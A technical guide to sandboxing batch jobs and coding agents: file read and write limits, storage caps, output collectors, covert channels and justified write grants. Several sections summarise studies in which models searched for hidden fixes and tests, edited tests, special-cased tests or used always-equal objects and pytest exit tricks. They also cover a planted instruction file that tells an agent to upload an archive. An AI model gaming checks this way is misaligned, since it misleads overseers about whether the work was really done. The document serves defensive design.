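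### What the job should be able to read

The protections so far stop a job from changing its inputs, but they don't limit what else it can read. Claude Code's sandbox, which users have to turn on, restricts writing much more than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer, including credential files, except for certain denied directories. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Users can block paths with `denyRead` and reopen parts of them with `allowRead`, or use a single setting to block the home directory and other locations of user files, except the working directories and a few listed exceptions.

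OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample Codex profile that takes the opposite approach and denies reads by default. It blocks access to the root directory and everything below it, then makes a minimal set of system folders readable, such as `/usr/bin`, because an agent needs common tools to work. It also makes the project folder writable and blocks the usual temporary directories. The profile is an optional example in a beta feature, so not every Codex user gets it. A Claude Code user can come close to it with the single blocking setting.

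Broad read access keeps more tools working, because many programs look for settings in the home directory. That makes it reasonable for an assistant on a programmer's laptop, provided the user blocks the credentials, but this reasoning does not apply to the example job. Lists of forbidden files can also have gaps that are hard to see. Codex can deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, a common place for passwords, but on Linux it may have to search for matches before the sandbox starts. If it searches only three folders deep, a `.env` file deeper in the project could remain readable.

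The file rules in Claude Code and Codex don't cover everything the agent can do. Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files runs outside the sandbox, so a `denyRead` rule doesn't stop it, and the user needs a separate permission rule to block it. Codex's profiles apply to local commands but not to connected apps or tool servers. For users who want a single boundary around everything, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

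Besides protecting secrets, another reason to limit reading is that agents search for answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large projects. The models worked in a read-only container without network access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code from the project's history. Nearly every model still looked for the official fix or for hidden tests. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the repository the project was copied from might still contain the fix. It searched for deleted versions, tried to contact kernel.org and looked across the disk for another copy of the source code. It found nothing and went back to writing its own plan.

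Gui defines cheating so broadly that listing the folder of installed headers can count as the most serious kind, though an engineer might do the same to check how a library works. The models also differed. Claude Opus 4.8's only listed behaviour was looking up installed packages in one task, which Gui considers ordinary work. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models. Even so, the DeepSeek model wrote down what it was looking for, which leaves little doubt about the purpose of its searches. Removing the answers kept the model from finding them, which making the files read-only would not have done. On a laptop with broad read access, the same searches would have gone through the user's home directory and other projects.

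### Writable, read-only and hidden tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat when they can edit their tests. It changed the tests for 103 self-contained problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real projects from SWE-bench so that they contradicted the task descriptions. One version altered a single expected value, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. The other kept the correct test and added a contradictory one. Models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Since a correct program would fail these tests, every pass counted as cheating.

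With writable tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on those tasks. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs checked for a particular test and returned the answer it expected, while others counted how often the test called them and changed their answer on the next call. The two models also created values that counted as equal to anything.

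The researchers then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from passing by editing a test. This helped most with models like Opus 4.1, and much less with models that had other ways to cheat. The researchers enforced "read-only" by undoing any edits before scoring, not by having the operating system block them. The operator of the example job would get the same effect by discarding a copy-on-write layer and running the original tests.

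These models are more than a year old, and the tasks were deliberately impossible, so the percentages do not predict how often a current agent will cheat at ordinary work. Some passes may also have been clumsy attempts to satisfy both the description and the tests. The comparison between levels of access is more useful than the rates, because the tasks and models were the same at each level.

Instructions had a large but uneven effect. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, although both prompts told it not to modify the tests. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and ask for a person worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Opus 4.1. An operator can easily offer this option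 alongside read-only tests.

### What read-only tests do not prevent

A program being tested can interfere with the process that runs it and reports the result. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes this problem in pytest, which runs the model's code and also loads configuration files that the model supplies. The code can end the test process early with a success signal or return an object that counts as equal to everything, and a configuration file can make failures appear as passes. None of these methods changes a test file. The study's stricter evaluator treats an early exit as a failure, compares the program's output as plain text and does not load the model's configuration files.

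It also matters whether the whole test directory is read-only or only the files in it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged an instruction not to change the tests, then created a new file in the test folder. The file was apparently just for running the agent's own check, but a leftover file can affect a later test run. If `/task/tests` is a read-only mount, the agent has to put its extra test in `/tmp`.

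Houlamy and colleagues go further and separate running the tests from judging the results. Their system, SplitBench, copies the files the agent changed into a fresh environment and runs the program there on the test inputs. A trusted program outside that environment compares the outputs with the expected answers, which never enter it. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives `ace`. The environment receives the expression but not the answer, so even code that has taken over the whole environment can pass only by returning `ace`, not by reporting that the test passed.

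The researchers used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench's grades matched the original graders' on 98.7% of attempts. During the conversions, the agents also wrote 429 attacks, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench none. SplitBench's perfect score is weak evidence, since the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected all of its attacks, but the original graders' failure on more than half is informative. In a separate test, adversarial agents could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts, and most of the others exploited weak tests from the original tasks.

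A simpler precaution is to add the grading material only after the agent has finished. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this with its scoring guide. It also stops any processes the agent left running and takes the grade directly from the grader's output, not from a file the agent could have changed. Adding the guide late keeps the agent from reading it while it works, but code that runs during grading could still find the guide if both are in the same environment.

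The example job can adopt most of this with little work because it produces a single results file. The operator can leave some read-only sample tests in `/task/tests`, so the agent still gets feedback, and keep `/task/expected` outside the sandbox. After the job ends, a trusted program can compare the results file with the correct values without running any of the job's code. An agent could still pass by guessing if there are only a few values to match, so the hidden set should include cases the sample tests do not cover.

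## How are outputs kept small and few?

Once its inputs are read-only, the example job can write only to `/out` and `/tmp`. Its results file and figure total about 2 MB, but the policy allows 20 MB so that an unusually long results file doesn't fail the run. It also allows 16 files instead of two, which leaves room for drafts under temporary names. The tenfold size margin is a judgement, and an operator who has measured a few trial runs can choose a smaller one.

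The cap on `/tmp` mainly keeps one faulty job from filling the disk or memory that other jobs share. The cap on `/out` is much smaller because someone has to review the output. The byte limit alone doesn't make that easy, since even 20 MB of plain text is about 10,000 pages at 2,000 characters a page. Limiting the number of files helps more, because a reviewer who expects two files will notice a third but probably wouldn't notice one extra file among thousands.

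A job can also produce a lot of output without writing to `/out` or `/tmp`. Container software usually stores whatever a program prints in a log outside the sandbox, where the caps on those directories don't apply. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, the size that Docker reports for a container omits these logs, which can grow large unless the operator has set up log rotation (discarding old log files as new ones fill). For example, an agent stuck on a failing command can print the same error for hours. The operator should cap the log too, for instance by keeping only the first and last 500 KB.

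### Data that leave in the results

A program can use its output to leak data it was only supposed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else, and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the service's owner. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the service did its work badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

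Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and other stored state that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill it sends through its owner. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the slowdown.

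In the example job, `/out` is a legitimate channel. Its cap is 1% of the size of the data, so a hostile package would need a hundred runs to copy everything uncompressed, or twenty if the records compress to a fifth of their size. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory between calls, and deleting `/tmp` after every run helps meet that requirement. But a package in a nightly job can use the date to select which part of the data to send, so it doesn't need a saved record of where it stopped.

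The 20 MB cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets, because a 40-byte access key would fit within it half a million times. A package could hide the key's 320 bits in the last bits of 320 colour values in a figure that contains millions of them, and nobody would see a difference. The way to protect a key is to keep it out of the sandbox.

An operator can reduce the leak much further by restricting the form of the output. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only "a few bits or tens of bits". If the example's results were just ten four-digit numbers, they could carry at most about 133 bits, so leaking a 40-byte key would take three runs. A trusted program would have to draw the figure from those numbers, because a picture supplied by the job could hide much more data. Few jobs have results this simple. Lampson's rule for stopping the leak completely is that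 the customer must determine everything that goes into the channel, for example by calculating the bill from published prices.

Programs can use read-only inputs to send each other messages. In one of Lampson's examples, a system refuses to open a file while another program has it open. A service that can only read the file can still signal a 1 by holding it open and a 0 by closing it, with two more files to coordinate the timing. Linux normally lets many programs open a file at once, but its `flock` call places a similar lock and works on files opened only for reading. Two jobs that share one copy of `/task/data` could therefore exchange messages, which matters if one of them has network access. Giving each job its own copy prevents this.

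Other covert channels are harder to close. Purdue University lecture slides summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but could close covert ones only by slowing the system unreasonably. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much data a covert channel can carry. This is reasonable for most jobs, provided the network is closed and no hostile program runs beside the job to receive the signal.

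### Limits that refuse the write

Storage limits differ in what they count and when they take effect. Under most of the limits below, the kernel refuses a write that would exceed the limit, but Kubernetes normally measures usage and ends the job after it has exceeded the limit.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| tmpfs size and file count | Memory pages and inodes in one mount | The write fails |
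| Project quota (hard limit) | Disk blocks and inodes in a directory tree | The write fails |
| Fixed-size disk image | Everything in the image, including the filesystem's own records | The write fails |
| Per-file size limit | The length of each file separately | The process ends, or the write fails |
| Docker's `--storage-opt size` | The container's writable layer, without logs, volumes or bind mounts | The write fails |
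| Kubernetes' `ephemeral-storage` limit | Writable layers, logs and temporary volumes on disk | Kubernetes ends the job after a later check |

A tmpfs is a filesystem that the kernel keeps in memory, and it suits small areas like `/out`. According to *tmpfs(5)*, it uses only as much memory as its files need, so an empty one with a 20 MB limit uses almost none. The operator sets the two limits with the options `size` and `nr_inodes`. The suffix `m` means 1,048,576 bytes, so `size=20m` allows nearly 5% more than 20 MB. Setting `size=20000000` gives a limit of 20,000,768 bytes, because the kernel rounds up to whole pages of 4,096 bytes.

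To allow 16 files, the operator needs `nr_inodes=17`, because the top directory uses one inode. Subdirectories and extended attributes (extra labels attached to files) also count toward the limit, according to the Linux kernel's *Tmpfs* documentation.

If the operator sets no size for a tmpfs mount, its limit is half of the machine's memory, so two such mounts can fill it. Docker's *tmpfs mounts* gives the same default for containers. A size of zero removes the limit. The kernel documentation warns that oversized tmpfs mounts can deadlock the machine, because killing a process, the kernel's usual remedy for a memory shortage, doesn't free the files.

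Project quotas cap a directory on an ordinary disk, so they are better for large scratch areas. Each file has a project number, new files inherit their directory's number, and the kernel keeps a running total of blocks and inodes for each number. XFS and ext4, two common Linux filesystems, support project quotas. The operator should set a hard limit, since a job can exceed a soft limit for a grace period. Each job also needs its own project number, because directories with the same number share one allowance, and one job could use all of it.

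A job must not be able to change its files' project number. Kubernetes' *KEP-1029*, a design document for measuring storage with quotas, therefore requires containers to run in a user namespace, a private set of user identities in which the kernel blocks such changes. According to the manual page *xfs_quota(8)*, XFS never enforces limits on the superuser or on project number zero, so it is safest to run the job as an ordinary user. XFS may also refuse a write slightly early, because it reserves the most space an operation could need, typically tens of blocks more than it uses.

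A fixed-size disk image gives the same protection without quota support. The operator creates a 20 MB file, puts an empty filesystem in it and mounts it at `/out`. The filesystem cannot grow beyond its file, though its own records take up some of the 20 MB. The operator should reserve the file's full space on the host in advance. Otherwise the host's disk may fill up first, and the job will get errors while `/out` still appears to have room.

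Virtual disks work the same way, but root inside a virtual machine can write any bytes to the disk, including a malformed filesystem designed to exploit a bug in the kernel that later mounts it. So the host should not mount the disk directly. A second disposable virtual machine can read it and pass on the files.

According to *getrlimit(2)*, `RLIMIT_FSIZE` sets a maximum size for any file that a process or its children write. A process that tries to exceed the limit receives a signal that ends it by default, or an error if it handles the signal. The limit doesn't cap total output, so a job limited to 20 MB per file could still write a thousand files and fill 20 GB. It also applies in every directory, so it would prevent the example job from creating a 100 MB temporary file even though `/tmp` has plenty of room. A related setting, `RLIMIT_CORE`, is more useful here because setting it to zero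 stops a crashing program from saving a copy of its memory to disk.

In a container, the operator has to match the limit to the place where the job writes. Docker's `--storage-opt size` limits only the writable layer over the container's image. Changing a file's permissions can copy the whole file into that layer. With the `overlay2` storage driver, the option works only if the underlying disk uses XFS with project quotas enabled, according to Docker documentation reproduced in Co-op Cloud's *overlay2*. Fresh installations of Docker Engine 29 and later store images differently, so an operator should test the option before relying on it. The example job has a read-only root, so it has no writable layer to limit, and its scratch space can be a tmpfs with its own size and inode limits, set with `--tmpfs /tmp:size=512000000,nr_inodes=10001`.

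### Limits that stop the job afterwards

Kubernetes lets users set an `ephemeral-storage` limit for each container and a `sizeLimit` for each temporary volume, called an `emptyDir`. It usually enforces these limits only after data has been written, by measuring how much a pod (one or more containers that run together) has stored and evicting (ending) the pod if it has gone over. Kubernetes' *KEP-361* explains that Linux control groups, which limit memory and processor time, have no equivalent for disk usage.

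Kubernetes normally measures usage by scanning the directories about once a minute. KEP-1029 points out that a pod on a fast disk can write 50 GB or more between scans. That is 2,500 times the example's output cap, and enough to fill many disks before Kubernetes reacts. Scans also miss deleted files that a program still has open. KEP-1029 includes a short program that writes about 20 GB to such a file despite a 2 MB limit, and the scans never detect it.

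Kubernetes can use project quotas to count such hidden files, and reading the kernel's running totals is faster than scanning directories. But Kubernetes' *Local ephemeral storage* states that the quotas only monitor storage and do not enforce limits, and it lists the feature as a beta that is off by default. Kubernetes also ignores ephemeral storage limits on machines whose disks it has not been set up to measure. In a storage request, the suffix `m` means one thousandth, so `400m` requests 0.4 bytes.

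Eviction is good enough when one team runs its own jobs and mostly wants to catch accidents. If jobs come from people who don't trust each other, the operator needs a limit that makes writes fail once it is reached. The simplest way to get one in Kubernetes is to keep the temporary volume in memory, which makes it a tmpfs with an enforced size limit. Kubernetes then counts the files as part of the container's memory use, so a job with a 1 GB memory limit and 512 MB in `/tmp` has only about half left for the program. If the files and the program together reach the memory limit, the kernel may kill the program before `/tmp` is full.

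### A hundred jobs at once

Caps protect a machine only if it has room for every job to reach its caps at once. A hundred copies of the example job can store up to 53.2 GB, with 2 GB in the output directories and 51.2 GB in scratch space. If the scratch space is tmpfs, those 51.2 GB are held in memory. A machine with 64 GB of memory would then have 12.8 GB left, or 128 MB per job, for the Python programs, the output directories and everything else, which is too little for an analysis of 2 GB of data.

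The jobs will rarely all fill `/tmp` at the same time, and tmpfs uses no memory for unused space, so an operator might accept the risk and run them anyway. This is reasonable for unrelated jobs but unwise if all hundred run the same script, because a bug that fills one scratch directory will probably fill the others around the same time. When memory runs short, Linux can move tmpfs files to swap space on disk, which is slower. Docker's documentation warns that temporary data may then remain on the disk after the job, although a common reason for choosing tmpfs is to keep data off the disk.

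Scratch space is usually better on disk with a project quota, with only `/out` kept in memory. The hundred jobs then need 51.2 GB of disk, which is cheap, and at most 2 GB of memory for their outputs. Jobs that create many small temporary files will run more slowly this way, so an operator with few jobs and plenty of memory may still prefer tmpfs.

### Caps in coding agents' file policies

Current coding agents give users more control over where an agent can write than over how much it can write. OpenAI's published permission profiles for Codex let each path be set to `read`, `write` or `deny`, but have no field for a maximum number of bytes or files. The resource limits that Wang and Zheng list for Sandlock cover processes, memory, processor share and open files, but not the amount a command writes. Sandlock offers a storage quota only through its optional BranchFS layer.

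This gap matters little on a programmer's laptop, where a full disk is annoying but obvious, but it matters more on a shared server that runs agents unattended. The operator can close it without support from the agent by mounting a size-limited filesystem and making it the only place the agent can write. For Codex, that filesystem also has to contain the system's temporary directories, because the built-in `:workspace` profile makes them writable.

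### When a job reaches its cap

A refused write doesn't end the job by itself. Some programs report the error and stop, but others ignore it and leave an incomplete results file. This can be hard to notice, because a table of prices that ends 10,000 rows early is still a valid table. The operator can guard against this by having the program write the number of rows on the last line.

Rewriting an existing file at the cap can destroy the old contents, because a program usually empties the file before writing the new version, and that write can then fail. The `xfs_quota` manual describes this happening to people who save a document after reaching their quota. The example job can avoid it by writing to a new file in `/out`, such as `results.tmp`, and renaming it to `results.csv` when it is complete, so the old results stay in place until then. `/out` must briefly hold both versions, which is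 one use of the tenfold margin.

An agent that sees a "no space left" error may sensibly delete its drafts or shrink a figure. It may also move its results to `/tmp`, where the system will delete them when the job ends. Agents are less likely to move results there if the task instructions state the output cap and explain that only `/out` survives.

Kubernetes' evictions are harsher because they also delete the pod's temporary volumes, so a job that writes too many log messages after finishing its results can lose those results. Unmounting a tmpfs also erases its contents. Docker removes a container's own tmpfs mounts when the container stops, so the operator should create the tmpfs for `/out` on the host and bind-mount it into the container. The collector can then still read the files after the container stops.

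### The collector

The collector handles files that hostile code may have prepared, and it usually has access to more of the machine than the job did. It should start only after every process in the sandbox has ended, so that nothing can change the files while it checks them. It then looks for `results.csv` and `figure.png` by name and leaves everything else in `/out` behind, including any of the 14 other files the job can create.

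Links are the most serious danger at this stage. A job could replace `figure.png` with a symbolic link to a private key on the host. The job could not read the key itself, but a collector that follows the link would copy it into the results. On Linux, the collector can open the file with the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag, which makes the open fail if the name refers to a symbolic link. It should then check the open file, without looking up the path again, and reject anything that isn't a regular file with a single name. A named pipe, for example, looks like a file but can keep the collector waiting forever for data, unless the collector opens files in non-blocking mode.

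The collector has to check sizes again even though the kernel enforced the cap. A file can be much longer than the space it occupies, because Linux doesn't store long gaps in which a program wrote nothing. A job can create a file 1 TB long that takes up almost no space, so it fits under a tmpfs limit or quota. A simple copy would fill the gap with zeros and write 1 TB to the host's disk. The collector should stop copying after 20 MB in total, whatever length the kernel reports.

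The collector then checks the format. The results file should have the expected columns, a plausible number of rows, and values in a sensible range. The figure needs a limit on its dimensions because a small compressed file can decode to a very large image. A blank picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up only about 10 MB as a PNG file, half of the output cap, but 10 GB in memory at four bytes per pixel. The collector can read the dimensions from the start of the file and refuse anything above, say, 4,000 by 4,000 pixels before decoding the rest.

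Archives such as ZIP files raise the same problem, and the example job doesn't need them, so its collector rejects them. A collector that must accept archives should count the bytes as it unpacks them and stop at a fixed limit, because the sizes listed in the archive may be false. Image and archive decoders can also have bugs, so they should run in a small sandbox without network access.

If both files pass, the collector copies their contents into new, non-executable files that it owns. If either fails a check, it keeps neither and records the reason. It rejects the results file even when only the figure is faulty, because an unattended system cannot tell an accident from an attack.

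Files that pass these checks may still have unsafe contents. Wang and Zheng make a similar point about chains of sandboxed commands, where Sandlock limits what each command can do but not what it passes to the next. A spreadsheet program may treat a cell starting with an equals sign as a formula, and an AI agent reading the results may follow instructions in a text column. The example's collector can avoid both problems in `results.csv` by fixing the column headings in advance and accepting only numbers below them.

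## How is each writable path chosen and justified?

An operator setting up the example job for the first time does not know that it only needs to write to `/out` and `/tmp`. A good way to find out is to start with everything in the sandbox read-only except `/dev/null`, a special file that many tools open and that discards whatever is written to it. The operator runs the job, records each write that the kernel refuses, and decides what to do about each refusal. They then repeat the process until the job finishes and its results pass the collector's checks.

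### Recording refused writes

Agent Safehouse, a project for sandboxing agents on Macs, recommends the same starting point: deny everything, watch the system log while the command runs, and turn each refusal into the smallest rule that would allow it. However, turning every log entry into a rule grants too much. According to *debug sandbox*, a page from a copy of Codex's source code, Codex can list refusals after running a command on a Mac. In the page's sample output, a command tries to save one word to a file in the home directory, and the list shows two attempts to write to the terminal, one attempt to read a system setting, and one entry for the file. The command's error message mentioned only the file, so rules for the other three entries would have granted access without fixing any reported problem. The tool can also miss processes that end very quickly, so the operator should read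 the job's own error messages too.

Some tools discover which paths a command needs by running it without restrictions. The sandbox program nono had a learning mode of this kind in version 0.49 and warned users that the command would have full access to their system. By version 0.62, nono had changed the default on Macs to run the command inside the sandbox, use the refused accesses to identify paths, and offer to save a change to the user's profile. This is much safer for unchecked code.

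A job run on a read-only filesystem often stops at the first serious write failure, so the operator may need several runs to find every path it writes to. A copy-on-write layer is quicker because every write succeeds inside the layer, and the operator can list them all after one run. However, that list is longer because it includes writes the job didn't need.

### Use and need

A trace of a program's writes can include paths the job doesn't need. Suppose a plotting library saves its font cache in `/var/cache/fonts` if it can and in `/tmp` otherwise. A trace from a machine where both are writable would contain only `/var/cache/fonts`, and a policy copied from that trace would grant write access to it even though the job could use `/tmp` instead.

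A refusal can also result from a mistake somewhere else. SELinux, a Linux security system, decides on access by comparing labels on programs and files. The audit2allow tool turns logged refusals into rules that allow the access, but Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* advises against using it as the first response. The administrator should first check for a wrong label, which is common when a website is in an unusual directory, and then for a change in the program's configuration. In the example job, if a script tries to write to `/output` because of a typo, the operator should correct the script rather than grant the path.

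Taking access away and running the job again is a better test of need than tracing a successful run. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for permissions requested by a project's instruction files. In its example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's instructions tell the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. If the agent did both, it could still produce correct code, and a trace of that run would include the archive, the transfer program and the server.

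Aletheia runs the task once with every requested permission, then once more for each permission with only that one removed, always from the same starting files. It marks a permission as unnecessary if the full run and the restricted run both pass the task's tests and the restriction reduced what the agent could reach. The check on reach is needed because grants can overlap. If all of `/tmp` stays writable, removing a grant for `/tmp/fonts` changes nothing, so a successful run would not show whether the job needed that access. The example's two write grants take three runs to test.

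A failed run does not prove that the job needed the missing permission, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. An operator who removes several grants also has to test the remaining ones together, because the plotting library works without `/var/cache/fonts` or without `/tmp` but fails without both. Shi and colleagues' system flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in their evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at about $0.22 per file. However, every test used one model and the same small renaming task, and a permission that is useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing a release.

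### Paths that trial runs miss

Programs use some paths only occasionally, for example to write a crash report after an error or to move data to disk when memory runs short. If a job needs a certain path in one run out of 50, ten trial runs have an 82% chance of missing it. The operator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the path at least once. Provoking unusual behaviour takes fewer runs, and the operator can do this by testing the job with a damaged input file, the largest expected data set, little memory, and empty caches, as on a first run.

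Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017) tested a related method in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*. They ran automatic tests on containers, recorded which system calls (types of request to the kernel) the programs made, and blocked all others. The resulting policies blocked nothing legitimate when they tried typical uses based on the containers' documentation. But typical uses are the ones testing is most likely to cover. Linux also has only a few hundred system calls, whereas a program can create any number of new paths.

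Upgrades can also change what a job needs. Red Hat's *Evolving Rules and Broken Applications* gives the example of a new version of PostgreSQL that does something legitimate but blocked by the existing policy. The operator should therefore repeat the trial runs after upgrading a tool.

### Redirect, scratch space or grant

If the job still works when a write is refused, the refusal can stay. If it doesn't, it is usually best to redirect the tool to a directory that is already writable, because this adds no path to the policy. Some tools can write only to a fixed path, even though nobody needs the files after the job. The operator can mount a small, empty scratch area there, but the mount hides any files the directory already contains. The operator needs to grant write access to a persistent directory only when the files have to outlive the job or another program looks for them there.

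Trial runs of the example job might produce these refusals:

| Refused write | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/out/results.tmp` | Grant `/out` | The collector takes the results from there |
| A temporary file in `/tmp` | Mount scratch space at `/tmp` | Nobody needs the file after the job |
| `/var/cache/fonts` | Redirect to `/tmp/fonts` | The plotting library has a setting for this |
| `/task/tests/.pytest_cache` | Leave refused | pytest works without its cache |
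| `~/.cache/pip` | Leave refused | Other programs would later use the files |

The narrowest workable grant is often a directory rather than a single file. A program that saves by renaming a temporary file, as the example job does with `results.tmp`, needs write access to the directory and fails if the operator has mounted only the output file as writable. A writable directory that contains nothing else avoids the problem.

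Most coding work seems to fit within a few writable directories. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench benchmark under a policy that let them write only to working and temporary directories and to certain settings and cache folders. The policy also limited network access to a fixed list of sites and removed administrator privileges. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote compliant solutions for another 32, often by changing where a tool writes. For example, they set `HOME=/app/home` so that Git could save its user settings, and used pip's `--target` option to install Python packages in `/app/pylib`. Of the remaining seven tasks, six explicitly required a write to a read-only location, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`, and one needed a blocked website.

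The agents had more trouble with such workarounds. Nobody had told them about the policy, so they discovered each limit through an error. Under the restrictions, every agent's solve rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks had become impossible, which explains part of the drop in solve rate. File rules were probably not the main cause of the rest, because only 158 of 2,051 trials recorded a refused file operation, compared with 500 that recorded a blocked network connection. An operator can leave the agent less of this work by setting up redirections before the job starts and listing the writable paths in its instructions.

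Later programs must also be able to find the redirected files. In one task, every agent installed a statistics package in a folder of its own, and nearly all the runs calculated correct answers. But every run failed the benchmark's checks because a new session of the statistics software did not search that folder. Setting the location for every program is safer than setting it inside a single script.

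### The justification record

A short written record for each write grant lets somebody review the decision later. It should include the path, the program that needs it, who will read the files afterwards, the size cap, how long the files last, and the condition for removing the grant. Who will read the files deserves the most thought, because it determines whether a bad file can spoil only the job's own work or also harm other programs.

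| Path | Program that needs it | Who reads the files later | Cap | Lifetime | Remove the grant when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/out` | The analysis script | The collector, then the people who use the results | 20 MB, 16 files | Until the collector finishes | The job no longer returns files |
| `/tmp` | Python and the plotting library | Only programs in the same job | 512 MB, 10,000 files | Until the job ends | The job passes its tests without it |
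| `~/.cache/pip` (refused) | pip, Python's package installer | Every later installation by the same user | None proposed | Indefinite | Not applicable |

An agent might make the refused request when it tries to install a faster library for reading tables, because pip tries to use its package cache in the home directory. A shared cache would save time on later installations, but hostile code in the job could replace a package there with an altered one. The user might later install that package outside the sandbox, where it would run with all the user's access. OpenAI warns about this danger for shared directories and for scripts that package managers run automatically. The job's network is also closed, so pip could not download the library. If the job needs it, the operator can add it to the read-only libraries before the next run.

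Davidovich and colleagues' policy left the agent's `~/.cache` writable. Each trial ran in its own cloud sandbox, so this was less risky than it would be on a laptop, where the same directory may hold files that dozens of other programs rely on.

The condition for removing a grant should be testable. "When no longer needed" is too vague to prompt anyone to act. A script can instead drop one grant at a time after each upgrade and check whether the job still passes.

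### The policy as a Codex profile

The file rules for the example job fit into a short permission profile in OpenAI's format for Codex:

```toml
default_permissions = "price-report"

[permissions.price-report]
description = "Analyse prices; see price-report-grants.md"

[permissions.price-report.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"/task/data" = "read"
"/task/tests" = "read"
"/out" = "write"
":slash_tmp" = "write"

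[permissions.price-report.network]
enabled = false
```

`:minimal` stands for the system folders that common tools need, and `:slash_tmp` stands for `/tmp`. If the job's Python libraries are outside these folders, they need another `read` line. OpenAI recommends building on one of its own profiles to keep protections such as a read-only `.codex` folder. The example doesn't, because the `:workspace` profile would also make the project folder writable, and this job doesn't need to change that folder.

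The format has fields for the path and the type of access but not for the rest of the record, so any command in the sandbox can write to `/out`, not just the analysis script. The mounts have to set the size caps, and the host has to delete the files when they expire. The `description` field can hold a short explanation or, as here, the name of a file that contains the full record, but a profile that extends this one does not inherit the description. The operator can also use a small script that compares the profile with the record and blocks the job if a `write` line has no entry.

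A few other tools can tie access to a particular program. nono can run a tool such as Git in a separate sandbox with its own file grants, so the agent can use Git without getting Git's file access. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, ties only network access to particular programs. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*, the network rules specify which programs may contact which addresses, while the file rules list paths that apply to the whole sandbox.

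### Grants that change during a job

Some jobs need write access at one stage and not at the next. Wang and Zheng give the example of `npm install`, which downloads a JavaScript project's dependencies into a folder called `node_modules`. The tests that follow need to read these files but not change them. If the tests could write there, a hostile package could alter other libraries, and the changes would affect every later run that used the folder.

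Sandlock can tighten its rules while a job is running. The operator supplies a function that Sandlock calls when the job takes certain actions, such as starting a program. When the function detects the test program, it can withdraw network access and block paths for the rest of the run. But Wang and Zheng acknowledge that recognising a program by name has the same weakness as matching command text. A hostile install script could therefore avoid triggering the stricter rules. Linux also normally checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a process left over from the install step might keep writing to a file it had already opened.

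Two separate sandboxes avoid these problems. The operator ends every process from the install step, then starts the tests in a new sandbox where `node_modules` is read-only. NVIDIA's OpenShell requires this approach because it locks file rules when a sandbox starts, though it allows changes to network rules while the sandbox is running.

If the example job needed extra packages, its install step could have a network connection and a writable `/deps` directory, but no access to the data. The analysis step would then have the data and a read-only `/deps`, but no network. A malicious package could still falsify the results or hide data in them, but it would never have the data and a network connection at the same time.

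### Requests made while the job runs

An assistant that works on whatever its user asks cannot have a complete list of the paths it will need in advance, so Zed's agent can ask for more access and give a reason. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the user can grant access for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. The prompt covers the path, the purpose and the lifetime of the grant, but the user still has to consider who will read the files later and how much the agent might write.

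The agent writes the reason itself, so a model following hostile instructions can supply a convincing one. The user should check whether the reason fits the path. Saving a build cache is a plausible reason to write to `~/.cache/my-tool`, but not to the whole home directory. Zed advises users to deny a request that is too broad and ask the agent for a smaller one, and to give unfamiliar commands only one-time approval.

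Permanent approvals need more care. Zed saves them in a settings file, and its sample entry contains a path but no reason or expiry date, so users should occasionally review the list and delete entries they no longer recognise. On Linux, approving unrestricted writes also makes commands use the computer's real `/tmp` instead of the fresh one Zed normally gives each command.

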